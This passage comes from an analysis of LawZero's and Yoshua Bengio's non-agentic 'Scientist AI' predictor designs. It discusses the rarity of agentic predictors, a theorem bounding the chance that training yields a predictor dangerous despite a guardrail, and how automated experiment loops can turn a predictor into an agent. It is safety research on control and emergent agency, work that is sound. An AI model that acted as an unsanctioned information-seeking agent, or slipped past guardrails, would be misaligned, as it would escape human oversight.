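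LawZero replies that predicting deception is different from deceiving. Its system would treat a fraudster's message as evidence about the fraudster and estimate the probability that the message is true. Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop users of a public version from asking how agents would behave, for example what an expert chemist would do in the user's position.

This reply fits the Scientist AI, which gives the probability of a statement, better than it fits the pipeline's predictor, which produces the next observation. When the log comes from an online shop, that observation may be a customer's message, and predicting the message is the same computation as writing it. A developer could restrict the predictor to questions with short factual answers, such as whether the customer will cancel the order. This loses detail but makes the output much harder to misuse.

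To simulate cups, walking robots and most chemistry, developers can leave agents out of the simulator. The objection is then weak, unless the predictor started from a language model, which already contains knowledge of agents.

### How rare are agentic predictors?

Yoshua Bengio argues more generally that a predictor is very unlikely to become an agent by accident. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates this with Go. Suppose one move in a hundred is good enough and a win takes a hundred such moves. A random policy then wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio proposes measuring agency by the number of bits needed to pick out the policies that win, which is about 664 here. Each additional bit halves the share of predictors that are that agentic, so highly agentic predictors are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors.

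The rarity of agentic predictors isn't enough to keep training from finding them. AlphaGo's training found winning policies, which are just as rare, because it rewarded winning. Bengio's argument therefore depends on consequence invariance, which removes any signal that would steer training towards agentic predictors. This is why Bengio rules out both real-world feedback during training and any incentive based on anticipated feedback.

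The 2026 paper turns this into a theorem about predictors that work behind a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it seems likely to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount despite the guardrail. They group predictors with similar losses and prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

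R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were a million, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Nobody can compute C or R in practice. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, and the harder part is arguing that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because, under consequence invariance, training does not directly favour dangerous predictors over others with a similar loss. They expect R to be small because a difficult harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in total. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

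This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence matters a great deal, because a neural network's errors usually aren't independent. If one network in a thousand has a misconception that makes all 10,000 judgments wrong together, the probability that they are all wrong is 10⁻³. Researchers could look for such cases by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones. Finding several would refute a claim that R is tiny, but finding none would not prove it.

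The theorem also does not cover the errors that matter most in a simulator. It measures harm using the probabilities of the ideal posterior, given the prior and the data. If every record comes from a simulator with too little friction, the ideal posterior may also underestimate friction, and a predictor that matches it would still count as safe.

Of the four designs, the fresh predictor with a frozen log fits Bengio's assumptions best. It starts from random weights, where a coherent goal is unlikely, and the consequences of its answers don't affect its training. Using a shared base model undermines the argument because the network no longer starts from random weights. If a planner is attached, the rarity of agentic predictors is irrelevant because someone has deliberately supplied a goal.

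### Who acts on the answers

The fresh predictor can predict what a push would do, with a level of confidence, and can also help choose experiments. The 2025 paper describes a separate generator that proposes an experiment more often the more information the experiment is expected to provide. To estimate that information, the system draws a theory from its posterior, predicts the experiment's result as if that theory were true, and repeats this for many theories. Suppose two equally likely theories put a cup's tipping height at 4 cm and 6 cm. A push at 5 cm would provide one bit of information because the cup would tip only under the first theory, while a push at 9 cm would provide none because it would tip under both.

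People then have to perform the experiment, observe the result and add it to the data. Because the predictor keeps no memory between queries, someone must also include the result in the next question for the answer to take it into account. Much of the agency lies in these steps. If a program carries out each suggested push, records the result and asks for the next push without waiting for approval, the program and the predictor together form an agent that seeks information.

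Even with people in charge, the predictor's suggestions influence the data that train its successor. Judging each new predictor by its accuracy on experiments it proposed recreates the incentive that Krueger and colleagues found, but over months. Using a fixed set of experiments chosen by someone else avoids this.

This division of labour suits tasks in which people have time to think. A chemist who waits a week for the result of an experiment can also wait an hour for an answer from the predictor. A walking robot can't wait for an answer when it has to correct a slip, so it needs its own controller. The predictor can help engineers design that controller and find out in advance where it might fail.
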